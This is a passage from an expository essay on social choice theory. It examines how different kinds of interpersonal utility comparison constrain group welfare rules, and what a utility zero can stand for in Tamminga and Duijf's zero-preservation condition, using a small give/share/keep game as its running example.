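A group should still take *real* changes into account. If $i$ inherits money and becomes better off by 10 whatever happens, the minimum ought to reflect that. Measuring $i$'s utility on a new scale can also add 10 to every value, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which of the two has happened.

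### Which rules each kind of comparison allows

Arrow thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. A group that accepts this has very few rules to choose from, even if it knows how strongly each member prefers one option to another.

The case of two agents shows why. Suppose the group's ranking depends only on utilities and satisfies strong Pareto, and that each agent's zero and unit are arbitrary. In the conflict between giving and sharing, changing $j$'s zero and unit can turn 10 and 4 into 10 and 5. The group must therefore rank (0, 10) against (3, 5) the same way as against (3, 4). It can't be indifferent both times, because strong Pareto ranks (3, 5) above (3, 4), so one of the agents gets their way. Other choices of scale turn these numbers into those of any other conflict between the two, so the same agent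 gets their way every time, however little they have at stake.

d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, surveys the results for larger groups. If no comparison between members is possible, strong Pareto leaves only a fixed hierarchy, in which the first member's preference decides, then the second's if the first is indifferent, and so on. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each member's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if we can't compare these strengths between people.

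Giving everyone a common zero doesn't help either, as long as its position is arbitrary and each agent keeps a separate unit. To see why, add 20 to both agents' utilities, double $i$'s, subtract 20 from both, and halve $i$'s. If $i$ started with $u_i$, the four steps lead to

$$u_i+20,\quad 2u_i+40,\quad 2u_i+20,\quad u_i+10.$$

Agent $j$'s utility is back to its original value, and $i$'s is 10 higher. Every step was an allowed change of scale, so the group can't compare utility levels. The product avoids this problem because its zero is fixed.

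If gains and losses are comparable but levels are not, the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers gives the sum, because their condition about constants says that levels aren't comparable. We can replace their anonymity condition with the much weaker assumption that, for any two members, some gain to one exactly offsets some loss to the other. This gives a weighted sum.

If levels are comparable but gains are not, the group can't give the worse-off moderate priority. Suppose it must choose between (2, 3) and (1, 100). If it picks (2, 3), the worse-off agent gains 1 and the other agent loses 97. An increasing function can turn 1, 2, 3 and 100 into 1, 2.9, 3 and 3.1. The choice is then between (2.9, 3) and (1, 3.1), where the worse-off agent gains 1.9 and the other loses only 0.1. A group that helps the worse-off agent in the second case must also do so in the first, because it can't tell a small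 loss from a large one.

If the rule must also satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, only leximin and leximax remain. Separability means that members who fare equally well in two profiles shouldn't affect how the group ranks those profiles. Leximax starts from the best-off member, so a single case in which the group sides with the worse-off agent rules it out. d'Aspremont reports that without separability, some fixed position in the ordered list of utilities must determine the ranking of any two profiles that differ at that position. This position could be the lowest or, for example, the median.

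The sum satisfies separability and also sides with the worse-off agent in some conflicts, so the difference between the sum and leximin depends entirely on which changes of scale the group must ignore. D'Aspremont calls this a "disturbing conclusion". It need not be disturbing, because the dispute can still be about justice rather than measurement. The theorems apply whether a group lacks the information or refuses to use it. A utilitarian may know who is worse off and hold that it doesn't matter, and a Rawlsian may say the same about the size of gains.

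Suppose next that both gains and levels are comparable. Kevin Roberts showed that the group then has many options, including

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{average}+\alpha\times\text{minimum},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, this favours sharing if $\alpha$ is above 1/3. Such compromises violate separability, because the ranking can depend on the utility of a bystander whom $i$'s choice doesn't affect. With $\alpha=1/2$ and a bystander at 0, giving scores about 1.7 and sharing 1.2. With the bystander at 10, giving scores 3.3 and sharing 4.3. A group of three or more that requires separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and some concern for the worse-off can only use leximin or a rule that agrees with the sum whenever two sums differ. If the group also requires that small changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking, only the sum remains.

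A fixed zero allows intermediate rules again. When only the common unit of utility is arbitrary, changing that unit should not change the group's choice. If utility is measured in money, for example, the group should make the same choice whether it counts in cents or in thousands of dollars. Moulin calls this condition independence of common scale. If all utilities are positive, this condition, separability, strong Pareto and continuity together lead to the power means, possibly with weights. Power means with exponents above 1 favour inequality.

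A fixed unit without a fixed zero leads to another family, which economists call Kolm–Pollak functions. With equal weights they are

$$K_r=\frac1r\log\left(\frac1{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}e^{r u_i}\right),$$

with the average taking the place of the formula at $r=0$. As $r$ goes to minus infinity, $K_r$ approaches the minimum. For $r=-0.1$, giving scores 3.8 and sharing 3.5, so the pair should give. For $r=-0.2$, the scores are 2.8 and 3.5, so it should share. Adding 1 to everyone's utility always raises $K_r$ by 1. With non-negative utilities, $K_r$ is zero only if everyone has zero, so it satisfies the converse condition but isn't always zero-preserving, however close it comes to the minimum.

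### Where could the comparisons come from?

One old proposal is to measure utility in just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences a person can detect, and to count each as one unit for everybody. d'Aspremont quotes an objection by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which two voters disagree about two candidates and each also ranks 98 people who aren't standing. One voter cares about a single issue and sorts all hundred into "for" and "against". The other places all 98 between the two candidates. The second voter distinguishes 99 steps between the candidates and the first only one, but this hardly shows that the second voter cares more.

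Happiness surveys have a similar problem. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) point out in *Fair Utilitarianism* that both methods assume different people's perceptions are comparable, which is far from obvious.

Another approach is to ask whether one would rather be $i$ when $i$ shares or $j$ when $i$ gives, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The answers rank the levels, which is enough to apply the minimum. People may answer differently, but Harsanyi believed that they would agree if they knew enough, because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. Rawls instead wanted citizens to agree publicly on an index of primary goods and base comparisons on it, so that nobody would have to measure satisfaction.

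In engineering, the answer can vary from one problem to the next. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, propose that designers of systems such as power grids and road networks first decide what is comparable and then choose a rule accordingly. They work with costs, but in terms of utility their recommendations are:

| What is comparable between agents | Rule |
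|---|---|
| Levels only | Minimum |
| Gains and losses only | Sum, possibly weighted |
| Both | Average plus a term that depends on how far each agent is from it |
| Neither | Product of the agents' gains over a benchmark outcome, possibly weighted |

In the first row, comparable levels lead to the minimum only with an extra equity condition, which Shilov and colleagues mention in a footnote. Without it, the theorems also allow a rule that favors the best-off. In the last row, the group avoids Arrow's impossibility result by letting its ranking of two outcomes depend on a third, the benchmark.

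Their example for the last row is irrigation. Farmers grow different crops on different soils, so a regulator can't easily compare what a litre of water is worth to each of them. Suppose farmer $i$ gains $q_ix_i$ from an amount $x_i$ of water, and the benchmark is to receive none. If the exponents $c_i$ stand for the farmers' water rights, the regulator maximises

$$\prod_i(q_ix_i)^{c_i}.$$

The unknown numbers $q_i$ only multiply the product by a constant, so they don't affect the best division. That division gives each farmer water in proportion to $c_i$. With 100 units of water and rights of 1 and 3, the farmers get 25 and 75. Many places already divide water in proportion to rights. Under the unweighted sum, the regulator would have to know the $q_i$ and would give all the water to the farmer with the highest $q_i$.

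In Shilov and colleagues' other example, 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share the last stretch of road, which has a fast and a slow link. If only gains and losses of time are comparable, it doesn't matter who takes the fast link. If total delays are comparable too, the designer can compensate the long-distance commuters for the time they have already lost. If delays aren't comparable at all, Shilov and colleagues suggest measuring each person's gain relative to the traffic that would result without any control. Comparability is partly a political decision here, since the designer may know how long everyone has been driving and still decide not to count it.

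Shilov and colleagues also ask which statements about a group's utility remain true when the scale changes. Under the sum, keeping, giving and sharing have values of 5, 10 and 7, so moving from keeping to giving is 2.5 times as large an improvement as moving from keeping to sharing. This remains true if we add 10 to each of $i$'s utilities, but giving is no longer twice as good as keeping, because the sums are then 20 and 15. When only gains, or gains and levels, are comparable, ratios of differences are meaningful but ratios of values are not.

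Whether a group's utility is zero also depends on where each agent's zero is set. A group may therefore know enough to choose by the sum or the minimum but not enough to say whether its game is zero-preserving. To say that, it needs a fixed zero for each agent, but not comparable units, because multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number neither creates nor removes a zero.

### Adding 1 to every utility

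Tamminga and Duijf note that any game becomes zero-preserving if we add 1 to every utility. Zero-preservation would then seem to cost nothing.

In their theory, utilities are never negative, so after adding 1, every group has a utility of at least 1 at every profile. Since no subgroup ever has zero, a condition about what follows from a zero can't fail, and neither can its converse. As shown earlier, no formula can satisfy both conditions when one agent has zero utility and another has positive utility. Adding 1 avoids this problem only by removing the profiles where it arises.

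The addition also affects how group utilities relate to individual ones:

$$\min_{i\in G}(u_i+1)=\min_{i\in G}u_i+1,\qquad \frac1{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}(u_i+1)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}u_i+1,$$

$$\sum_{i\in G}(u_i+1)=\sum_{i\in G}u_i+|G|.$$

If a group's utility was the minimum or the average of its members' utilities, it still is after we add 1 to every utility. But if it was the sum, it no longer is for groups of two or more. When $i$ gives, the agents' utilities rise from 0 and 10 to 1 and 11, which add up to 12, while the pair's utility rises from 10 to only 11. We can fix this by adding $|G|$ to each group's utility instead of 1. Every group then ranks profiles as before, its utility is again the sum of its members' utilities, and there are still no zeros. For the product, no single constant added to the pair's utility works, because the product rises by different amounts for giving, sharing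 and keeping, from 0, 12 and 0 to 11, 20 and 6.

Before the members adopt a plan, adding 1 makes no difference to what anyone ought to do, because every group's ranking stays the same. After they adopt one, it can. Under the sum, the plan to give left $i$ with 0 whether or not she complied. With 1 added first, the result is different:

| Action of $i$ | $i$'s utility plus 1 | Pair's sum plus 1 | $i$'s utility after the plan to give |
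|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Share | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Keep | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Giving is now $i$'s only optimal action. Using 2 for the pair's constant would make no difference, because the plan would be the same.

The order of the steps matters, which it wouldn't if adding 1 only changed the scale. If the pair adopts the plan first and we add 1 afterwards, $i$ gets 1 from all three actions and the tie remains. Adding 1 first raises the value of every permitted outcome but leaves forbidden outcomes at 0, so they are now worse than the worst outcome in the original game. Keeping the original utilities and assigning −1 to forbidden outcomes would give the same result.

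This is a substantive claim about $i$. It might be true if breaking an agreement brought shame or a penalty that she minded more than ending up with nothing. But if it is true, she has a reason to follow a plan that requires her to give up everything, and we no longer need zero-preservation to guarantee one. If we instead always assigned forbidden outcomes the lowest utility available to $i$ in the game, that value would also rise by 1, and the addition would change nothing.

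In Tamminga and Duijf's theory, zero is the value of a broken agreement. A member has a reason to follow a plan if some permitted outcome is better for her than a broken agreement. That value could also be higher than zero. If $i$ could break the agreement and still expect a utility of 3, she would have no more reason to share than to break it, and the plan that worked under the minimum would fail. Zero-preservation prevents a group from assigning a positive value to an outcome that is no better for one of its subgroups than a broken agreement.

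### What else could zero stand for?

A common way to fix a scale is to assign 0 to each agent's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Adding up utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism, a name Fleurbaey and Zuber trace to Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens. In the game of giving, sharing and keeping, the scaled utilities are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0) respectively. Each pair sums to 1, so relative utilitarianism ranks all three actions equally, while the minimum still ranks sharing first.

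Critics object that a best outcome can matter much more to one person than to another. In an example by Luce and Raiffa, a rich person and a poor one both face a gamble over a single dollar. Defenders such as John Isbell and Uzi Segal reply that the scale gives each person's best outcome equal weight for the sake of fairness, not because the dollar matters equally to both. Arrow also objected that adding an option can change how the group ranks the existing ones. If $i$ has a fourth action with utilities (10, 0), the scaled sums for giving, sharing and keeping become 1, 0.7 and 0.5. If the fourth action has utilities (0, 20) instead, they become 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which reverses the order.

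Scaling utilities from 0 to 1 also creates zeros. Suppose a game has two profiles, with utilities (2, 3) and (3, 2). No agent has zero utility in either profile, so the game is zero-preserving under every rule we have considered. On the new scale, the profiles are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the game is no longer zero-preserving under the sum or the average. Scaling gives every agent a zero at their worst profile, unless they are indifferent between all profiles. If no agent is indifferent, the scaled game can be zero-preserving under the sum only if all agents have the same worst profiles.

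An option that nobody would choose can therefore make a difference. Suppose $i$ can also wreck everything, leaving both agents with −5 on the original scale. If zero marks each agent's worst outcome, we must add 5 to all utilities, so giving leads to (5, 15), sharing to (8, 9), keeping to (10, 5) and wrecking to (0, 0). Only wrecking now gives either agent zero, and it gives zero to both, so the game is zero-preserving under the sum. The option with the highest product also changes from sharing to giving, which now has a product of 75 compared with 72 for sharing.

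Fleurbaey and Zuber are more worried about how this scale treats people with different attitudes to risk. Suppose incomes range from 0 to 100, and at income $y$ one person's utility is $y/100$ while a more cautious person's is $\sqrt{y/100}$. At an income of 25, their utilities are 0.25 and 0.5. If both would have the same income, anywhere between the extremes, a group that maximises the sum would rather admit the cautious person, although caution seems more like a burden than an advantage.

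One proposal is to give everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line. If we call the line an income of 1 and set utility to 0 there, one person's utility might be $\log y$ and a more cautious person's $1-1/y$. At half the poverty line, these are about −0.7 and −1, and at twice the line they are about 0.7 and 0.5, so the cautious person is worse off in both cases. If everyone is risk-averse, a little extra income also adds more utility for anyone below the line than for anyone above it. But with this zero, people below the line have negative utilities, so the minimum is no longer guaranteed to preserve a zero.

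In John Nash's theory of bargaining, zero is what each agent gets if there is no agreement, and the product multiplies the agents' gains over this point. This requires no comparison between agents. If we add 10 to all of $i$'s utilities, we also add 10 to what she gets without an agreement, so her gain stays the same. But the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Two people with 10 units to divide should take 5 each if both get nothing without an agreement. If the first could make the second lose 4 units by walking away, the product would be highest with 7 for the first and 3 for the second, because each would then gain 7 compared with no agreement.

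If $i$ would keep everything without an agreement, the utilities relative to that outcome are (−5, 10) for giving, (−2, 4) for sharing and (0, 0) for keeping. Both agents have zero utility when $i$ keeps, and neither does when $i$ gives or shares. The game is therefore zero-preserving under the sum, which it wasn't before.

In population ethics, zero marks a neutral life. A group could likewise choose a neutral level of utility in a game. If that level is 4 on the original scale, the utilities become (−4, 6), (−1, 0) and (1, −4). When $i$ shares, $j$ is at zero and the pair's minimum is −1, so the game is not zero-preserving even under the minimum. If the neutral level were 3, sharing would give (0, 1) and the minimum would preserve $i$'s zero.

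Such a zero needs a justification that preferences among a fixed set of outcomes can't supply. Nebel (2024) considers an interpersonal ratio scale the strongest on which we could plausibly measure welfare. Such a scale has a fixed zero and a common unit, so it makes sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel studies what would follow if we could construct ratio scales for welfare as we do for length. A rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the other laid end to end. For welfare, one might try joining stretches of life, and a stretch would then have zero welfare if adding it made a life neither better nor worse.

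The table applies these meanings to the game of giving, sharing and keeping.

| What zero stands for | Give | Share | Keep | Zero-preserving under the minimum? | Under the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's worst outcome | 0, 10 | 3, 4 | 5, 0 | Yes | No |
| The same, if $i$ can also wreck everything | 5, 15 | 8, 9 | 10, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Something 1 unit worse than the worst outcome | 1, 11 | 4, 5 | 6, 1 | Yes | Yes |
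| The outcome without an agreement | −5, 10 | −2, 4 | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A neutral level of 4 | −4, 6 | −1, 0 | 1, −4 | No | No |

A "yes" doesn't ensure that $i$ has a reason to follow a plan. If zero is the outcome without an agreement, the sum still favours giving, which leaves $i$ with −5. Once the pair has adopted the plan to give, she would get 0 by breaking it, so her optimal actions are the two that the plan forbids. In their proof, Tamminga and Duijf exclude such cases by assuming that utilities are never negative.
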